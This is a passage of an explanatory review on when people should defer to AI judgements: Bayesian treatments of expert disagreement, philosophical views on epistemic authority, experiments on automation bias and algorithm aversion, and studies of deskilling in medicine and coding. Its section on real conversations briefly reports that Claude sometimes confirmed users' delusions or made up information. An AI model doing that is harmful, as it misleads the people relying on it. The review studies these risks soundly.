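AI wrong, archivist right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

probability that the AI is right = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%

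Her dissent should therefore lower her confidence in the AI's verdict from 90% to 79%, but she should still accept it. When they agree, the same method gives 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. If she ignored her own view, she would be 90% confident in the AI's verdict every time, which is correct on average but too high when they disagree and too low when they agree.

On both views, then, she should accept the AI's verdict. They differ only about how confident she should be, which matters when an action requires a certain level of confidence. If the library buys only letters that are at least 85% likely to be genuine, an archivist who follows preemption will buy this letter, while one who weighs the total evidence will have the ink tested first.

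Each further dissenter who is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, divides the odds in the AI's favour by 7/3:

| Independent dissenters | Odds that the AI is right | Probability that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |

Three dissenters are enough to change the choice. Grundmann can accept this because he allows a layperson to count other people's verdicts even when he doesn't allow her to weigh the evidence herself. In his example, 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time do the same calculation independently and all get the same answer. Their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each layperson is right 51% of the time, 55 who agree would be enough to outweigh the expert.

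This concession causes trouble for preemption when the archivist is one of the three dissenters. If she leaves out her own verdict, she counts two dissenters, gives the AI a 62% chance of being right and accepts its answer. A visitor who asked all of them would count three dissenters, give the AI a 41% chance and reject its answer. It is hard to see why the archivist should reach a worse conclusion than the visitor just because one of the verdicts is her own. A defender of preemption could let her count herself as a dissenter, but then the view would differ little from its rival.

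These figures depend on the assumption that people's errors are independent. Suppose the archivist learned her trade from the same catalogue of handwriting that the AI's developers used, so that a forger who copies the catalogue fools both. She is still right about 70% of letters overall, but about only 25% of those the AI gets wrong. She then disagrees with the AI on a quarter of letters, whether it is right or wrong about them, so her disagreement is no evidence against its verdict. Her confidence in the AI should stay at 90%, as it would under preemption. Similarly, if three colleagues always make the same mistakes, their three verdicts count as one.

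Which view gives better advice therefore depends on whether a person's verdict adds information to the AI's, and working habits can affect that. Shi and colleagues' raters, for example, caught far fewer of Sonnet's errors when they had seen its suggestions. An archivist who wants her opinion to add information should form it before she looks at the AI's.

A fact that the AI lacks can matter much more than a general difference of opinion. Suppose the archivist holds the letter up to the light and finds the watermark of a paper mill that, according to her reference book, opened ten years after the date on the letter. The photograph did not show the watermark. The book could be wrong, so suppose she would find such a mismatch 30 times as often on forgeries as on genuine letters. The odds that the letter is genuine then fall from 9:1 to 9:30, a probability of about 23%. Both views allow her to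 reject the AI's verdict, since Grundmann's argument covers only evidence that the authority has already considered.

### When to withhold deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, turns the total evidence view into a rule for users. They should defer to an AI that has shown itself to be an authority, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
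- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The archivist should hesitate, for example, if developers tested the AI only on English letters and this one is in Portuguese, or if the AI has repeatedly accepted one dealer's forgeries. She should also hesitate if a conservator with an equally good record disagrees, or if she has found the watermark.

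Lange rejects preemption, but this rule resembles Grundmann's version of it, because both require people to defer unless they have a specific reason not to. The archivist's ordinary dissent is not on the list, so the rule does not require her to lower her confidence to 79%. The rule could also miss the three dissenters, since none of them is as reliable as the AI. To be covered, they would have to count as a single authority. Treating them as one is reasonable, since the three are right 93% of the time when they all agree. Lange's rule is easier to use than a calculation, but it gives less guidance when the choice depends on how confident to be.

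Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the standard for deference. A system must stay accurate over time and have its reliability checked regularly, and its users need some way to notice that one of the four situations has arisen. AI for reading medical images comes close when it has a narrow task and has passed rigorous clinical tests.

### Opacity, hidden errors and entrenchment

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human experts. One objection is opacity, since a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing its basis gives up her own reasons and receives none in return. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) notes that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. On the usual view, this requires trust between people who can answer for their actions, and an AI cannot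 answer for its actions. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if people accept responsibility for them.

Defenders of deference can reply that human experts are often opaque too. Sara cannot follow Einstein's reasoning, but she has good evidence that he reasons well about physics. Peters (2024) denies in *Living with Uncertainty* that trust in AI-based science requires full transparency. This seems right for a system with a long record on similar cases. But opacity still makes it hard to tell whether the AI has taken a particular fact into account. Lange suggests giving the AI the fact and asking for a new assessment. The archivist can describe the watermark and see whether the verdict changes, without understanding how the system works.

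Another objection is that AI errors come without warning signs. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, while an AI may sound the same as when it is right. Philosophers have mostly discussed the opposite case, in which an authority says something absurd, such as a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Grundmann argues that the patient can reject this advice for reasons outside the doctor's specialism, such as never having heard of any other doctor prescribing so many.

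Grundmann does not let the patient reject the doctor's claim about the pills merely for sounding absurd, because many truths sound absurd. For example, if someone added 12 metres to a rope that fitted tightly around the equator, it could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, although most people expect almost no gap. Grundmann accepts the awkward consequence that in an isolated community with no other source of medical opinion, it could be rational to believe the doctor, though he suggests that the high stakes might still justify waiting for a second opinion. None of this helps much when an AI gives a letter a plausible but wrong date, because only an outside check could reveal the error.

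Lackey objects that preemption can entrench extreme beliefs. Someone who grew up among extremists will tend to choose extremists as authorities, and under preemption they should then set aside the reasons that might have changed their mind. Jäger answers that these extremists are not authorities on his definition, because they are not better placed to know. He admits that this does not help people who choose the wrong authority. Lange adds that AI systems can influence what their users read, so those users may never see the evidence against what they believe. The total evidence view offers only limited protection, because people brought up on bad information will weigh new claims against that information.

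Deference can also leave a person with less understanding. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger criticised preemption as a "Hobbesian approach". He argues that a good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, not to swap all their reasons for her conclusion. Grundmann replies that a pupil can first accept the expert's answer, then try to work out privately why it is true. Once the pupil's own reasoning regularly leads to the expert's answers, the pupil can rely on it. This answers the objection for people who do the extra work, but deference gives them no particular reason to do it, and those who skip it may also lose skills they already have.

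### How can a novice tell which source is better?

So far the archivist has known how accurate she and the AI are. In practice she may have to choose between sources whose reasoning she cannot judge. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered how a novice might choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at how they argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right. Bell argues that much of the same evidence can help a person choose between two AI systems.

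Some of the ways a novice can judge human experts are less useful for judging AI. A novice who cannot follow a debate between experts may still notice that one of them answers objections quickly and well, but a language model can answer fluently whether or not it is right. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that future systems may be far more persuasive than people without being reliably truthful. A novice must also consider the interests of the company behind an AI, and perhaps whether the AI has aims of its own.

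Track records are usually better evidence, because a novice can often check a prediction without understanding how anyone made it. Goldman's example was an eclipse, which anyone can see when it arrives. But a short record can mislead. An AI that is right 70% of the time has about a 3.5% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 letters right. If the archivist tries thirty such systems, she should expect about one to score at least 90% by luck. A long record also loses value if the company updates the system or the new letters differ from the old ones.

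A person can also test an AI on questions whose answers they already know or can find. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) describes such claims as within our "epistemic reach". These checks can expose an unreliable system, but passing them does not show that it is reliable on the questions where people most need help, which they often cannot check. A second AI may repeat the first one's mistakes, as Gemini and Sonnet often did in Shi and colleagues' tests. Goldman made the same point about a guru with many devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing if they would believe whatever the guru said.

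Calibration can help a person decide when to trust their own judgment over an AI's. An AI that is right about 90% of letters overall may be 99% confident about some and only 60% confident about others. Suppose those figures are calibrated and the archivist is right 70% of the time on both groups. When she disagrees with the AI, it has about a 98% chance of being right in the first group and a 39% chance in the second, so she should accept its verdict in the first group and keep her own in the second. But someone has to check the calibration by comparing the AI's stated confidence with known answers, and it may not hold for a new kind of letter. A novice who relies on a published test must also trust the people who ran it.

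### Moral questions

Many people who would accept an AI's verdict on the date of a letter would be uneasy about accepting its verdict on whether eating meat is wrong. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills described a woman, Eleanor, whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a reliable friend told her so. Eleanor's belief may be true, but she does not understand why it is true. Hills argued that people need this understanding to act well, because they must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. An archivist who takes a letter's date on trust loses less, since she mostly needs the date to be right.

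Sarah McGrath argued in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that people can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but have no comparable independent way to check someone's moral judgements. They can test a supposed moral expert only against moral views that they or others already hold. So an AI that agrees with its users on every familiar case might be wise, or might merely share their mistakes. This makes it harder to choose a better source in ethics than in most other fields.

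Grundmann discusses a trusted pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men. A woman in the pastor's community can reject this if she knows that most other moral authorities disagree. Grundmann concedes that if the community is isolated, his view implies that she should believe the pastor. He accepts this, arguing that rational beliefs can be false. Many readers will instead take this implication as a reason to reject preemption in ethics, since preemption would require her to discard her own sense that the teaching is wrong.

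David Enoch defended deferring to another person's moral judgement in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). His example is someone who has too often supported wars they later thought unjust, and who has a friend with better judgement about wars. When the next war comes, this person can reduce the risk of supporting an injustice by following the friend's judgement. Insisting on their own would put other people at greater risk for the sake of their own moral independence. Paulina Sliwa argued in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often ask friends for moral advice when a decision is hard or when they suspect themselves of bias, and that this can be a sign of moral seriousness.

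These replies work best when the adviser is demonstrably better and a wrong choice would harm someone else. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home may suspect that tiredness is affecting her judgement. She can ask an AI for considerations she has missed and weigh them herself, which preserves the understanding that Hills values. If she still cannot decide, Enoch's argument gives her a reason to follow a better judge, but she would first need grounds for thinking the AI is one.

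## Why do people rely on AI too much or too little?

People who take advice from an AI can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong and their own judgement, or a check, would have been better. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Psychologists studied both long before language models existed, and their results can look contradictory. In some experiments people followed a machine's wrong advice, while in others they stopped relying on a machine that had just outperformed them.

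### Measuring the two errors

Researchers usually measure how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Neither number means much alone. Someone who ignores an AI completely never follows its wrong advice, and someone who accepts everything never rejects its right advice. On yes-or-no questions, the two rates together determine how many mistakes the person makes:

person's error rate = AI's accuracy × share of right advice rejected + AI's error rate × share of wrong advice followed

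Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 X-rays, and a doctor rejects 10% of its right answers and follows half of its wrong ones. She makes 9 mistakes by rejecting right advice and 5 by following wrong advice, for a total of 14, compared with 10 for the AI alone. She catches half of the AI's errors but would still do better to accept every answer. To beat this AI, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject an answer when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely.

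The share of wrong advice that people follow can also overstate over-reliance, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment with doctors training in breast imaging, counted a response as biased whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A better measure compares each person's answers with and without the advice.

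### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

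| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column shows accuracy with a right suggestion, not accuracy without help, so the drop combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The most experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that even experts can yield to bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

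In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. For scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings in both cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the two experiments don't establish how much experience protects people.

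A missing alert can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People rely on AI too much or too little partly because checking its work takes effort. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, although no trial has tested the idea.

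People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found some support for this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Volunteers in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The fluent wording of language models may add to overreliance, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. He also cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust confident advice.

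### The recruiter experiment

If people save effort by trusting a machine, a better machine might make them less careful. Dell'Acqua models this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a recruiter thinks an application is worth checking only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong about it. She checks the suggestions of an AI that is 85% accurate but accepts those of one that is 95% accurate. If checking always reveals the truth, she makes no mistakes with the weaker AI and is wrong 5% of the time with the stronger one.

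To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview on mathematical ability alone, and he could score their decisions because the applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told them roughly how accurate their system was. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period:

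| AI's accuracy | Suggestions followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters spent much longer on each application with the 75% system than with the 85% system, a difference far too large to be chance. But the evidence that they made better decisions with the 75% system is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be luck (p = 0.52). Recruiters using the weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a score that also included their confidence, but that result was only at the edge of statistical significance.

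The blogger Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. They were right only 74% of the time, so they must have rejected right suggestions more often than they corrected wrong ones. Recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong still rejected about 15% of its suggestions. Under-reliance lowered these two groups' accuracy more than over-reliance did, although people often cite the experiment as a warning about over-reliance.

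The result also depends on how often checking gives the right answer. In Dell'Acqua's model it always does, but his recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI. Collins adds that the instructions described the better system as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the wording might have affected recruiters more than the stated accuracy did.

### Algorithm aversion

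Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a machine's advice when they would accept the same advice from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict from business students' applications how well the students had done. Before the main task, some participants saw how 15 predictions, made by themselves, a statistical model or both, compared with the real results. A control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

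The model was the better option in every group, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted air traffic in American states, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four comparisons.

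People applied the same double standard when they rated their confidence. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it in all four studies that compared the groups, but seeing a human's larger mistakes reliably lowered their confidence in the human in only one of those studies.

One reason may be that people think an algorithm cannot adapt. Participants in these experiments tended to think that algorithms weighed information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, therefore tested whether people would accept a model if they could adjust it. Participants predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test and were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with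 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

How far people could adjust the model's predictions hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a later experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to ten percentiles and 68% when they could move them by up to two. People who could make these limited adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model and they stayed close to its predictions. When people could instead change half of the predictions by any amount, more of them chose the model than when they could change none, but their accuracy did not consistently improve.

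Giving people a little control is therefore an easy way to get them to use a good model. But an adjustment of two percentiles can barely correct an error of 17.5 percentiles, so it mainly changes how people feel about the model. It might make them equally willing to accept a bad one.

### How the findings fit together

Other experiments found instead that people preferred advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the advice less weight than laypeople did, and were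 less accurate as a result.

These results conflict less than they seem. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in human predictions. Aversion appeared after people saw errors, but *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that it disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger.

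How the choice is presented probably also affects how much people rely on AI. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to commit in advance to a series of predictions, which encourages them to think about everything that could go wrong. A radiologist who already has the AI's suggestion on the screen only has to agree with it, one case at a time. A hospital board might therefore refuse to buy an AI after hearing about one notorious mistake, while doctors at a hospital that already uses it accept its wrong suggestions too readily.

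The recruiter experiment suggests that the same people can rely on AI both too much and too little, because they cannot tell which suggestions are wrong. Raising their overall trust makes them accept more advice, both right and wrong, and lowering it makes them reject more of both. A good remedy has to help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Explanations

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answer, so that people can see when its reasoning is bad. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by having people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

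A recent experiment with a language model looks more encouraging at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, while others saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now an old model. The output was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

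| Output from GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy over no help | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong, and for the list they count only the top diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list followed GPT-4's wrong first choice most of the time, even though seeing alternatives might seem likely to encourage doubt.

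Spitzer and colleagues' figures give limited support to their conclusion that seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors notice and correct its errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only an answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, on 80% of cases instead of 75%, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning received better advice. Showing the reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format.

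### Answering first, warnings and training

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a company let its users choose the design, they would probably pick one that reduces over-reliance less.

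Warnings about AI errors are easy to give but have not worked well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. A general warning also doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so people who heed it will reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

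Training may not be enough to prevent overreliance either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than doctors who saw its ordinary suggestions. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

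In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggested showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, which it did poorly in Shi and colleagues' tests of routing. Having people answer before they see the AI's answer has the best direct evidence of reducing over-reliance, but it takes more time and users like it less.

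### Reliance in real conversations

Experimenters know the right answers, but people who ask an AI about their own lives often have nothing to check its answers against. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values.

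Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a partner, apparently sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

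These figures mostly measure a risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not harmful in itself, and a person who sends a well-judged message written by Claude may have lost nothing. Clear signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a distorted view of reality, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Under-reliance is even harder to measure from chat logs, since a user who ignores good advice has little reason to mention it.

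In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. So were those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it.

This matters for training, because developers use people's preferences to teach models how to reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

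## Do people lose the skills they hand over to AI?

Relying on an AI every day may affect what a person can do without it. Engineers met this problem decades before language models, when computers took over control of chemical plants and power stations and left people to watch the computers.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. In a chemical plant, the rest usually meant watching the controls and taking over if something went wrong. Taking over requires skill, and physical skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can change a setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but after years of only watching may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, as an inexperienced operator does. Yet the plant needs manual control mainly when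 it is behaving strangely, and controlling it then takes more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use. Operators also learn how an industrial plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills.

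Bainbridge doubted that people could supervise a computer well even if they kept their skills. Experiments had shown that people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. And when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions, it is setting what she called "an impossible task". The last irony she described was that the most reliable systems may need the most money spent on training, because their operators get so little practice in dealing with failures.

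### Deskilling, never-skilling and lapses of attention

Suppose a hospital's AI breaks down for a day, and a doctor misses more tumours than she did before the hospital bought it. She may have lost some of her skill by letting the AI do the work, which is called deskilling. Or she may still have the skill but look less carefully because she is used to the AI catching what she misses. That lapse of attention could pass within days of going back to unaided work. A younger colleague who misses just as many tumours may have never learned to find them, because the AI marked them throughout his training. This is called never-skilling.

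To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to test people without AI more than once. A deskilled doctor would perform worse than she did before using AI and would continue to do so after the hospital removed it, while similar doctors who never used it would show no such drop. A lapse would disappear quickly once she knew she was working without AI. Never-skilling involves no drop, so researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it, preferably assigning them at random and waiting weeks or months before testing them.

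### Colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen and switches on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate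 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.009), although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the difference. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

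Part of the fall could also be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, saw it drop by 12.1 points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, something else may have lowered it for everyone in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials comparing examinations with and without AI exaggerate its benefit if doctors who are used to AI do worse without it.

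Even if the AI did cause the fall, a lapse of attention seems more likely than deskilling. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and the data include only about 40 AI-assisted examinations per doctor. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. They use this to rule out other trends over time, but it also counts against deskilling. Their own explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

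A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) that looked 5 mm or larger. The rates in the two countries are therefore not directly comparable, but the changes within each row are informative:

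| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on other days in the same period | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last phases for either group. This is consistent with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. A lapse of attention would fit both results.

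The Norwegian trial does not prove that skills survived, however. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of those seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A decline limited to polyps under 5 mm would not have shown up in the trial, and such a decline is plausible because the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not fall in Poland either.

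### Learning with AI

The clearest evidence on never-skilling comes from randomised trials with learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

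Anthropic, where the research took place, reports in its summary *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) that the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

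Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
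| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. They chose how they worked, though, so they may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the engineers had been told to work as fast as possible. The trial shows that people can learn less from an hour's work when an AI helps, but it doesn't show whether they would catch up over the following months.

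*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several trials with other learners, which suggest that much of the effect on skill depends on what the AI provides. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. The tutor raised their practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Another group of students used a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. It raised their practice scores by 127%, and they did not do detectably worse on the exam.

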